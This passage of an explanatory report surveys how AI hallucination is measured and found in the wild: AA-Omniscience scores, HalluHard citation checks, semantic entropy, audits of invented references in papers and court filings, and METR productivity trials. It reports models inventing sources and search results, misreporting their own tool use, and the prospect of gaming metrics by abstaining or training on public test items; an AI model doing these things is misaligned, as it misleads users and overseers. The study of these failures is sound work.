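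The formula favors vague answers. A partially correct answer adds to the denominator but not to the count of errors, so a model can lower its rate by replying "about 25" instead of inventing a decimal. A user may prefer the vaguer answer, unless the decimal matters.

These numbers don't measure how often an ordinary user gets a false answer, because most people ask easier questions and many use a model that can search the web.

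### The figures for November 2026

Artificial Analysis switched in October 2026 to version 1.1 of the test, which has 3,000 questions, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The firm removed the 600 questions it had already published and those that had become too easy, corrected ambiguous ones and added new ones. It warns that scores from the two versions are not directly comparable.

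Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives hallucination rates on this version of the test of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. The 59% doesn't show that Astra has deteriorated since GPT-6 Astra, which had a rate of 51%, because the earlier model took the old test.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first in both accuracy, at 79%, and net score (formerly the index), at 67. The net score is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly, so the model got about 12% wrong. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't answer correctly, is therefore about 57%, give or take six points for rounding. Google's models are at the low end, with Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort each at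 4%.

Google's models have low rates, but they also give fewer correct answers and may know less. Fable 5.2 has the three highest net scores, at different effort levels, and the lowest of these is 64. At the settings with the 4% rate, neither Gemini model can have a net score above 64. Since they give so few wrong answers, their accuracy can't be above about 66%. Fable gets at least 13 more questions right out of every 100, but it also gets 12 wrong, compared with no more than about four for either Gemini model.

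Whether Fable or Carbon is better depends on how much harm an error does. Suppose Carbon gets 60% right and therefore 1.6% wrong. If each right answer adds one point and each error subtracts one, Fable scores 67 and Carbon about 58. If each error subtracts three points, Carbon scores about 55 and Fable 43. Fable is probably the better choice for finding leads to check, and Carbon for answers that will be copied into a contract.

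The firm publishes some of the questions, so developers might train on them. When version 1.1 launched, the average difference between 86 models' net scores on public and private questions was 0.2 points. This shows that the public questions are a fair sample, and a larger gap later would suggest contamination.

### Knowing more and guessing more

When the hallucination rate is calculated as wrong answers divided by all questions not answered correctly, it can rise as a model learns more. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and abstains on 30. Its rate is 20 out of 50, or 40%. Its successor correctly answers 20 of the 30 questions the first model abstained on and does the same on the rest. The successor is better, with 70 right and the same 20 wrong, but its rate is 20 out of 30, or 67%.

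A model that always abstains has a perfect rate of 0% and is useless. Its index would be zero. That would have placed it fourth among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues first tested, because all but three of them gave more wrong answers than right ones, according to the launch announcement, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025). Jackson and colleagues acknowledge the flaw but point out that no real model came close to exploiting it. The most cautious one attempted 42% of the questions, and the next most cautious attempted 65%.

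Some very small models have among the lowest hallucination rates. MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest in September 2026, at 1%, and LFM3-1.7B has the third lowest on the current version, at 8%. A model with one or two billion parameters can store few facts about subjects like tax law or copper mines, so it probably gets such a low rate by declining most of the questions. Anyone who chose a model by hallucination rate alone would therefore end up with one of these small models.

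In Artificial Analysis's overall Intelligence Index, accuracy counts for 10% and one minus the hallucination rate counts for 5%. A model that always abstained would get the full 5%. But a ten-point gain in accuracy raises the index twice as much as a ten-point cut in the hallucination rate, so developers who want a higher ranking still have more to gain from improving a model's knowledge than from training it to abstain when unsure.

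How much a model knows is still separate from how readily it guesses. In the first results, Grok 4 and GPT-5 both had 39% accuracy, but their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%, so Grok 4 answered about 39% of all questions wrongly and GPT-5 about 49%. Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of only 26%, despite its 16% accuracy. A developer can also improve accuracy and the hallucination rate at once. Artificial Analysis measured GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on the old version of the test, and Astra's hallucination rate was 51%, down from Sol's 92%, while its accuracy was four points higher. More frequent abstention can't fully explain this improvement, because abstaining doesn't raise accuracy.

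### HalluHard and claims with citations

Short questions are easy to grade, but people often ask for explanations and then ask follow-up questions. Fan and colleagues built HalluHard to test that kind of use. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, academic research and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. After each of the first two answers, another language model reads the conversation and asks a natural follow-up, so every conversation has three turns. The tested model must cite a source for its factual claims.

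An automated judge then picks out individual claims, searches for the cited sources and reads them, including PDFs. A claim fails if the source doesn't exist or its details are wrong (a reference failure), or if the source exists but doesn't support the claim (a content failure). In an example of a content failure from Fan and colleagues, a model cites the real paper on SimpleQA but describes the test as covering time-sensitive knowledge, when the paper requires answers that do not change over time.

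For programming, the judge looks at whole answers and flags any that install a package, import a component or call a function that doesn't exist. To limit costs, Fan and colleagues used 100 of the 250 questions in each of the other fields and sampled five claims per answer, for up to 1,500 claims per field.

| Field | GPT-5.2, reasoning | Same, with web search | Claude Opus 4.5 | Same, with web search |
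|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Claude Opus 4.5 with web search had the lowest average failure rate of any model tested, but about 30% of its claims or programs still failed. The average combines a share of claims in three fields with a share of answers in the fourth, so it isn't a rate for either claims or answers alone. All these models are about a year old, so their rates are not estimates for GPT-6.2 or Claude Fable 5.2.

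"Hallucination" has a broader meaning here than in AA-Omniscience, because a true claim also fails if the cited page doesn't contain it. The judge also makes mistakes. Two postgraduate students checked about 120 claims by hand and agreed about content on 92.5% of them. The judge agreed with their consensus on 87.9%. It works from about 1,500 words of selected text per claim, so it may miss a supporting passage elsewhere in a long paper. Errors on this scale could account for differences of a few points in the table, but not for the large differences.

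More reasoning did not consistently lower failure rates. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's failure rate fell from 46.4% without reasoning to between 25.7% and 33.5% with it, but medium effort did worse than low. Claude Opus 4.5's failure rate stayed near 45% from low to high effort, while the number of different sources it cited rose from 734 to 1,073. If the failure rate stays the same, a longer answer with more citations contains more errors, although it probably looks more trustworthy.

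Errors can also spread within a conversation. Between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a first answer reappeared later, because the model's earlier text is part of its input for later replies. The failure rate rose from turn to turn in law but fell in programming. Fan and colleagues think it fell because programming conversations narrow from building a whole program to repairing one function.

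### What web search fixes

Web search largely stops models from inventing sources. On the research questions, it cut Claude Opus 4.5's reference failures from 38.6% to 7.0% and GPT-5.2's from 28.1% to 6.4%. A model that has retrieved a paper can copy its title and authors instead of reconstructing them from memory.

Content failures also fell, from 83.9% to 29.5% for Claude but only from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2. The remaining failures arose partly because many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they found, so they described papers whose full text they had not read. GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often, while Claude cited more encyclopedia-style pages. Claude's lower rate may therefore reflect its choice of easier sources as much as more careful reading.

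Search made little difference to how often GPT-5.2 made things up on legal questions or Claude did on programming. Both rates rose slightly, by amounts small enough to be chance.

Search nearly solves the problem for a single fact that some web page states plainly. Fan and colleagues cite an accuracy of 95.1% for GPT-5 with reasoning and web search on SimpleQA. About 3% of that test's questions are faulty, so little room for improvement remained. Models have more difficulty when they must infer what a long document implies, combine several documents, or report on something that hardly anyone has written about. A lawyer who uses a model with search can therefore worry less about whether a cited case exists, but still has to read the case to check whether the model described it correctly.

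### Questions with something missing

Testers can avoid arguments about what a model ought to know by removing the information it needs, as OpenAI did when it deleted the images from questions about charts. Every confident answer then counts as an error, and the error rate is the share of questions that the model answers confidently, so a model can't improve its rate by knowing more.

The rate of confident answers about missing images fell from 86.7% for o3 to 9% for GPT-5. The drop is large enough to be convincing, but a missing image is easy to notice and easy to train for. The test doesn't show what GPT-5 does with an illegible chart or a report that lacks one page. A model that always reported missing images would also get a perfect score, so testers need to include ordinary questions with the images in place.

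As models rely more on tools, tool failures become a more important kind of missing input. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists a test with a broken search tool among its tests of deception. This grouping makes sense because a model that invents search results misreports its own actions as well as the facts.

Fan and colleagues wrote 350 short questions, some about invented research papers and artworks and others about real but obscure ones, such as papers with fewer than 50 citations. The models tended to decline the questions about invented items and to make up answers about the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suspect that obscure papers appear in the training data just enough to prompt a guess. That explanation fits the tracing of Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which recognizing a name switched off the model's default refusal. A test that used only invented names would therefore make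 models look more honest than they are about real but little-known subjects.

### Asking the same question several times

All of these tests need somebody who knows the right answer, or knows that there isn't one, and a user usually doesn't. In 2024 Sebastian Farquhar and three colleagues at the University of Oxford published a method in *Nature* that needs no answer key. It relies on the fact that when a model makes up a birthday, it will often make up a different one if asked again.

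The method takes several answers to the same question, generated separately with some randomness. A language model then sorts them into groups with the same meaning, putting two answers together if each implies the other. "Paris" and "It's the French capital, Paris" belong in one group, although their words differ. If pₖ is the share of answers in group k, the semantic entropy is

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

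Ten answers that all mean the same thing give an entropy of zero. If ten answers split four, three, two and one among four dates, the entropy is about 1.28. Ten different dates give the maximum, 2.30. The user, or the software around the model, can treat an answer as unreliable when its entropy is above a chosen limit.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on several language models and sets of questions. On average, a randomly chosen wrong answer had higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one about 79% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Entropy can therefore help people decide which answers to check first, but many wrong answers still have low entropy.

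The method multiplies the computation needed for each question by the number of samples. Some of the same researchers soon trained simple probes to estimate the entropy from the model's internal numbers during a single answer, which removes most of the extra computation. The safeguard that Kalai and colleagues tested on SimpleQA is similar to the original method but needs less computation because it compares only two answers.

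Repeated sampling misses errors that a model makes consistently. A model that learned a popular myth from its training text will repeat it in all ten samples, and the entropy will be zero, as it would be for a well-known truth. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledged this limit and designed their method to detect only arbitrary errors. Consistent failures are common on some tasks, including the easy prompts of *Humanity's First Exam*, although a model may fail the same prompt with different wrong answers, which sampling would catch. Taking a majority vote doesn't fix consistent failures either. For example, DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in DEEPSEEK in all ten trials.

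The method also raises false alarms. If someone asks for a good novel about the sea, ten different titles may all be good answers. It works only if the samples are separate. Asking "are you sure?" in the same conversation doesn't produce a separate sample, because the model reads its first answer before it writes the second, so asking again in a new conversation is a better check.

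## Invented content found in published documents

Many people don't check what a language model writes for them, and some of its errors end up in scientific papers, court filings and official reports. Invented sources are the easiest errors to count, because anybody can look up whether a paper or a court decision exists. Laboratory tests measure a model's output directly, while a published document contains only the errors that its author and any editor failed to remove.

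### An audit of 111 million references

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in about 2.5 million papers from 2020 to 2025. The papers came from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, where researchers post work before peer review, and from a 10% sample of recent articles in PubMed Central, an archive of peer-reviewed journal papers.

The team tested whether a work with the cited title exists. A program first searched for each title in two large indexes of scholarly work, allowing for small differences in wording, and matched 95.1% of the references. Most of the others were real, but some pointed to news stories and other non-academic sources, and some had titles that the program had misread. After a language model filtered out the non-academic sources and the team extracted the titles again, 1.54% remained unmatched. The team looked these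 up on Google Scholar and accepted a reference if it found a clear match, or if several papers had cited a work with the same title.

Some of the references that failed every step were real works that the indexes don't cover. The unmatched share had been fairly stable until ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so the team treated that level as the ordinary error rate and subtracted it. If, for example, 1% of references went unmatched in 2022 and 1.4% do now, then 1,400 of every 100,000 references are unmatched. About 1,000 of those would have been unmatched anyway, which leaves an estimated 400 hallucinations, though the method can't identify which references they are.

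| Collection | Estimated invented share, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

If the trends continued to December, these four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. That number is less exact than it looks, because the last four months are projected and nearly two-thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central, where the team evidently scaled up from its sample.

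Subtracting the old error rate also assumes that ordinary errors did not become more common. They may have, since indexes have had less time to add the recent works that 2025 papers cite. But rates of invented references were higher in papers whose abstracts showed more signs of AI-assisted writing, and in fields where such writing is common. Slow indexing would not obviously produce that pattern, so AI is probably responsible for most of the rise.

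Other features of the method make the estimate too low. An invented title that several papers have already copied would pass the Google Scholar check. The audit also doesn't count real papers cited for claims they don't make, which Zhao and colleagues consider the more common problem.

Most affected papers contain only a few invented references. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to 10% of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by 0.1 points. This suggests that many authors accepted some of a model's suggested references without looking them up, not that a few people generated whole papers. Invented references were more common in the social sciences and computer science, and among single authors and small teams. On arXiv, last authors on affected papers had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than last authors on comparable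 papers.

Invented references tend to name prolific researchers. When a listed author matched a real researcher, that researcher had on average 69% more publications than authors cited in real references from the same field and month. This would happen if the model filled in a likely name for the topic.

Few of these references were caught. arXiv's moderators do not systematically check reference lists. They rejected papers with invented references more often than other papers, but an estimated 78.8% of the invented references still reached the site. Zhao and colleagues also traced the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references. They found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained after editing, peer review and the authors' own corrections.

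A separate audit also found a rise in invented references, but found them in a smaller share of papers. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University led a team that scanned about 2.5 million biomedical papers for *The Lancet*, as The Decoder reports. According to Fortune (2026), one paper in 2,828 contained an invented reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Zhao and colleagues found that the share of papers with at least one invented reference had risen by at least two percentage points, or one paper in 50, in every collection. Their figure is a statistical excess, which may explain part of the difference, because it can include inventions that nobody could confirm individually and perhaps some real works missing from the indexes.

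### Invented cases in court filings

The best-known court case is Mata v. Avianca, from New York in 2023. Two lawyers filed a brief citing at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the court questioned them, they submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000.

This case is one of the earliest in *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that he had identified 2,334 cases worldwide by late November 2026. The database includes decisions in which the court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material and, as an exception, some in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. It therefore omits any fake citation that no court noticed. Many of the cases it lists did not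 lead to a penalty.

Langham (2026), in *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*, counted 11 United States cases in the database from 2023, 37 from 2024 and 524 from 2025. Another 668 followed in 2026 by July 27. Bloomberg Law's *More AI-Using Litigants Getting Caught Hallucinating* (2025), a separate analysis of court orders, found a sevenfold rise in 2025.

The growth may now have stopped. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth, apparently worldwide. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools. The decline will probably look smaller in a year, because cases from earlier quarters are still being added. The database held 2,184 cases on October 12, according to Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, and had grown by 150 when Robert wrote. Only 117 cases were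 from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the new entries were older, which is large compared with the drop of 59 from the second quarter to the third.

People without a lawyer were responsible for 405 of the 668 American cases in Langham's 2026 count, lawyers for 256, judges for four and expert witnesses for two. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) explains that people who represent themselves usually have no access to commercial legal databases and often don't know that a model can invent a case. The pattern is similar in Britain, where Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) provisionally attributes 64% of 100 entries to people representing themselves and 18% to lawyers.

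American courts imposed monetary sanctions in 97 of the 524 cases from 2025 and referred 59 matters to disciplinary authorities. In 37 of the 97, the sanction was between $1,000 and $5,000, the most common range. Vaquill found one sanction of about $110,000 in a case involving a lawyer, though its figures include awards of legal fees. Lawyers who hide the problem tend to receive harsher penalties. In February 2026 a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming. In June another appeals court fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practicing before it for six months.

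### Reports from consulting firms and a government

In July 2025 an Australian government department published a report on the welfare system. It had paid Deloitte 440,000 Australian dollars for the report, which cited academic papers that don't exist and included a made-up quotation from a federal court judgment. Chris Rudge, who studies health and welfare law at Sydney University, raised the alarm. Deloitte agreed to refund part of the fee (Newsday, 2025) and acknowledged in a revised version that it had used generative AI (Fortune, 2025).

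KPMG withdrew an October 2025 report about companies' use of AI after GPTZero, a firm that sells AI-detection software, examined it. The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies* says the report made false claims about AI projects at the bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service and two transport operators, all of which disputed the claims. City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations* says GPTZero judged that only five of the 45 citations pointed accurately to real sources. But The Decoder describes most of the citations as loose paraphrases and suspects careless use of AI search, so some of the apparently fake titles may be garbled versions of real ones.

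South Africa withdrew its national AI policy because at least six of its 67 academic citations were invented, according to The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report*. Such cases show that invented sources can get through an institution's review. They can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because nobody has checked a random sample of consulting reports or policy documents.

### Why rising counts do not imply rising error rates

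The number of recorded cases depends on at least four things:

recorded cases = documents written with AI × share of drafts with an invented source × share of those that the author fails to correct × share of those that somebody detects

The table uses invented numbers for court filings. Both later years have ten times as many recorded cases as the first year, although the model's error rate has halved.

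| | First year | Later year, much more use | Later year, less checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filings written with AI | 10,000 | 200,000 | 100,000 |
| Drafts with an invented case | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Of those, filed uncorrected | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| Of those, detected | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Recorded cases | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

When use grows twentyfold and nothing else changes, the chance that an AI-assisted filing contains an invented case falls from 2% to 1%. When use grows only tenfold but people leave twice the share of invented cases uncorrected, that chance stays at 2%. A better model could itself lead people to check less, because they stop looking for errors they rarely find. Someone who sees only the bottom row can't tell whether either of these happened or the model got worse.

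Use of AI in American courts has grown substantially. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) examined about 2.8 million federal civil filings and found that the share of plaintiffs representing themselves rose from 11.3% before generative AI to 16.9% afterward. In the types of case where the increase was largest, a test of writing style suggested AI use in about 14% of the newer complaints, after subtracting the share it flagged in older ones. The true share may be higher because a style test misses text that somebody has rewritten.

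LexBlog's *What AI hallucinations in law actually are* compares about 955 documented American cases of AI hallucinations with roughly 40 million lawsuits filed since January 2023, a rate of one in 41,000. The article notes that the 955 cases include only errors that somebody caught, and that the 40 million lawsuits include filings nobody wrote with AI. If people had used AI in 1% of the lawsuits, the rate among those would be about one in 400.

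The same problem affects the audit of scientific papers. The 0.39% for arXiv is a share of all references, while the models' error rate is a share of only the references they suggested. If models had suggested 5% of the references, nearly 8% of those would be invented and missed by the papers' authors. The arXiv share rose through August 2025 even as models improved, possibly because more researchers were asking models for references.

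We should be equally careful with falling counts. The decline in court cases during 2026 fits Charlotin's explanation, but lawyers checking more often after seeing colleagues fined could also explain it. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites research in which citation errors did not fall consistently across eight generations of ChatGPT models, and GPT-5.1 did worse than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. Courts may also be seeing fewer invented cases and more real cases that a model has misdescribed, which are harder to spot.

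### Detection, attribution and older models

People find more errors when they look harder. Lee knew of two or three British cases in February 2025 and had collected 100 by October 2026, but a lawyer who publishes a tracker also searches more and receives more tips. Charlotin's coverage is best for the United States because court records there are easier to obtain, so the 1,492 American entries in October don't show that American lawyers are more careless than lawyers elsewhere.

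Some of the errors may have nothing to do with AI. Tay (2025) points out in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* that references to nonexistent papers appeared before language models did. Lee includes suspected and disputed cases and warns that an entry doesn't establish that anyone used AI. Vaquill counted 587 American entries involving lawyers, of which 466 listed the tool only as "Implied" or "Unidentified". Zhao and colleagues could subtract the errors of earlier years, but nobody has a comparable baseline for courts.

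Published errors can also reflect older models. A court decision may come months after the filing, and a paper that appeared in August 2025 may contain references from a 2024 model. Many people use free versions, which may be weaker than the models that companies advertise. Paying for a specialized tool doesn't guarantee accuracy, since 30 to 40 of the American lawyer entries named a product sold to lawyers. The design of the tool seems to matter more than its price. Almost none of the 100 references that Tay tested from academic search tools were invented, because those tools retrieve real papers and use ordinary code to verify each citation.

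### The broadcasters' study of news answers

Testers can avoid the problem of undetected cases by choosing a set of answers in advance and checking all of them. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study the European Broadcasting Union coordinated with the BBC, did this for news. It involved 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages. Their journalists evaluated more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, according to Security Management's *With AI News Summaries, Verify Then Trust*.

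The journalists found significant faults in 45% of the answers. *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, from the participating broadcaster DW, describes this as the share that misrepresented the news. The figure isn't a hallucination rate, because the journalists judged accuracy, sourcing, context and whether the assistant had kept opinion separate from fact, and an answer could fail without containing anything false. Broadcasters compete with AI assistants for audiences, which may have made the journalists stricter, though they are well qualified to notice a distorted news story.

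The study followed a smaller BBC study from February 2025. The EBU (2025) was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but it does not seem to have published a repeat in 2026. The 45% figure therefore describes the assistants of 2025, and the share that the same journalists would fault today is unknown.

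## Trials and case studies in real work

A model that makes mistakes can still save time if people can fix its drafts faster than they could do the work themselves. Benchmark scores and counts of invented references don't measure this, so researchers have timed people at work and asked those who would have to use a model's output whether they would accept it. The results range from programmers working more slowly with AI to an engineer supervising the rewriting of half a million lines of code in 11 days.

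### A randomized trial with experienced programmers

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, ran the best-known trial in early 2025 and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 programmers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects. They had worked on their project for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

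Each programmer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the programmer could use AI on that task. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid them $150 an hour.

In METR's trial, programmers defined each task before a coin flip decided whether they could use AI, so they could not look more productive with AI just because the work was split into smaller pieces or the code was padded. Earlier field studies had counted lines of code or the number of changes, which splitting and padding can inflate. Programmers in METR's trial wrote 47% more lines for each hour the work was forecast to take when they could use AI, so a study that counted lines would have recorded a large gain.

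The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without, and took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% longer, so the true slowdown could be small. The raw averages differ by 34%, but the tasks where AI was allowed happened to be slightly harder according to the forecasts, and the 19% figure corrects for that.

### Felt and measured speed

The programmers thought AI had made them faster, even after the trial. Becker and colleagues also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result, and their predictions were further off than the programmers' estimates.

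| | Change in time with AI | Time for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 61 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 62 minutes |
| Programmers' forecast before the tasks | −24% | 76 minutes |
| Programmers' estimate after the trial | −20% | 80 minutes |
| Measured | +19% | 119 minutes |

The programmers reported their own working times, so they had a fair idea of how long the tasks took. A programmer who believed that AI had saved 20% on a task that took 119 minutes would have to think it would have taken about 149 minutes without AI (119/0.8). The programmers probably misjudged how long the work would have taken without AI. Users can't do the same task for the first time both with and without AI, so they have to imagine one of the two times.

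The same programmers were reasonably good at telling long tasks from short ones. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, both with and without AI. So an experienced programmer's estimate of a task's length can be useful even when they misjudge how much AI helps with it.

Becker and colleagues labeled screen recordings to see how programmers spent their time. When programmers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. They spent a larger share writing prompts, waiting for the model and reviewing its output, and were idle somewhat more. Some found that working with AI took less effort, which could make it feel faster, but the evidence for this explanation was unclear.

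The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the model's suggestions, and most said they made major changes to clean up its code. AI slowed them more on tasks they already knew well. The programmers also reported that the models lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects, such as why earlier contributors had built something in a certain way. Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five, though they caution that the trial was too small to test each one separately.

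The trial is good evidence about how these tools affected programmers who knew their projects very well. As Becker and colleagues say, it doesn't show that AI slowed programmers in general. In an earlier experiment they cite, programmers built a simple web server 56% faster with AI. That task was unrepresentative too, but in AI's favor, because the models' training data probably contains many simple web servers.

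### The follow-up and the people who refused

METR started a second trial in August 2025 to see whether newer tools had changed the result. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain why they no longer trust the second trial's design. Ten of the original programmers took part, along with 47 new ones from a wider range of projects, including some that were smaller and newer. They submitted more than 800 tasks.

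METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the returning programmers, with a confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the new recruits, it estimates a 4% reduction, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. METR calls the first result "a speedup of -18%", where the minus sign means that tasks took less time. Both intervals include zero, so on these numbers alone AI might have made no difference.

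The bigger problem is that some programmers and tasks are missing from the data. More programmers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

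Suppose a programmer has nine tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours without AI and two hours with it. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20, a saving of 47%. If the programmer keeps the tenth task out of the trial, the measured saving is zero.

METR therefore considers its estimates a likely lower bound and thinks AI probably sped up these programmers by early 2026, compared with its estimates from early 2025. It calls the data "only very weak evidence" of the size of the speedup. METR had cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably also contributed to the refusals. Some programmers found it hard to report their time because they worked on something else while an agent was running.

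People who refuse to work without AI expect it to help, but the first trial showed how wrong such expectations can be, which is a good reason not to estimate the size of the missing speedup. Still, people seem unlikely to mistake a two-hour job for a 20-hour one, and METR's conclusion requires only that some of the withheld tasks have a gap that large.

### Measuring speed when nobody will work without AI

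Later studies have mostly stopped comparing AI users with unaided people. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 30, 2026) describes a pilot in which all participants used AI but were randomly assigned different models. They had eight hours of active work to speed up a model-training script. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with the older Claude Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

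Setting the task in advance also stops participants from withholding the jobs they most want to use AI for. But the pilot doesn't show how either group would have done without AI. If Opus 4.6 slowed people down, people using Fable 5 could be 1.8 times as fast as those using Opus but less than 1.8 times as fast as people working by hand. The pilot also used a single optimization task with a result that a computer can time, which is unusually well suited to AI.

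*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes METR's attempt to measure AI's effect on a whole company. Between August and October 2026, a METR team spent 11 weeks examining data from Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance.

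The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to a note in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, so outsiders can't check the central estimate. That estimate also can't be compared with the 19% from the first trial, because it measures how fast models improve, which depends on more than how fast each researcher works.

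### Code that passes tests but that maintainers would reject

The first trial's result was surprising partly because models at the time could solve about half of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding test that OpenAI later abandoned because of flawed problems. METR then asked whether the projects' maintainers would have wanted those solutions.

Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project, reviewed 296 AI-written changes from three of the benchmark's 12 projects, covering 95 of its 500 problems. The AI systems ranged from an early Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written a change. After adjusting for inconsistency among the maintainers, METR found that they would have rejected roughly half of the changes that had passed the benchmark's tests.

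METR measured that inconsistency by mixing in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers approved only 68% of these, so a rejection doesn't always mean a change is bad. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 0.68. If the maintainers approved a model's changes for 34% of problems, its corrected score would be 50%, because that is half the approval rate of the human-written changes.

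On average, the corrected scores were 24 percentage points below the automatic test scores. Without the correction, the gap would have been 35 points, with about a third of it due to the reviewers' strictness or inconsistency rather than flaws specific to the AI's code.

Some rejected changes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others passed the tests but broke unrelated code or failed to fix the fault. A single rejection rate counts all of these equally, although a working fix that is hard to read may take a maintainer a few minutes to deal with, while one that breaks something else unnoticed can take days.

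METR warns against reading the result as a limit on what the models can do. A human programmer usually gets comments from a reviewer and revises the change, but the agents had one attempt and no feedback. Better prompts might also have fixed many of the style problems. The comparison may also have favored the human changes, because some reviewers could have recognized work their project had accepted years before. The 24-point difference measures the error somebody would make by treating a benchmark pass as finished work.

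### Two tests of paid work

Two benchmarks test models on work that people are normally paid to do, and they give very different impressions of what models can do. OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, covers 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and financial analysts. An experienced professional compares a model's output with another professional's, without knowing which is which. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 in December 2025, it reported that graders rated the model's work as good as or better than the professional's in 70.9% of comparisons.

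The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI created the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI on freelance projects. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes 240 projects in 23 fields, worth more than $140,000 in total and representing over 6,000 hours of professional work. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with a paid professional's and decide whether a client would accept the AI's version. GPT-5.2 succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

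The best score has since risen to 15.8%, or 38 of the 240 projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports this score for Claude Fable 5 in July 2026, compared with 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5.

#### Why the scores differ so much

Project length does not seem to explain the difference between models' results on the freelance projects and on GDPval. The freelance projects took professionals more than 25 hours on average, much longer than a typical GDPval task, but the Center for AI Safety found that models did no worse on the longer projects than on the shorter ones. Models could not do some jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music or testing a real-time game, but they finished in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours.

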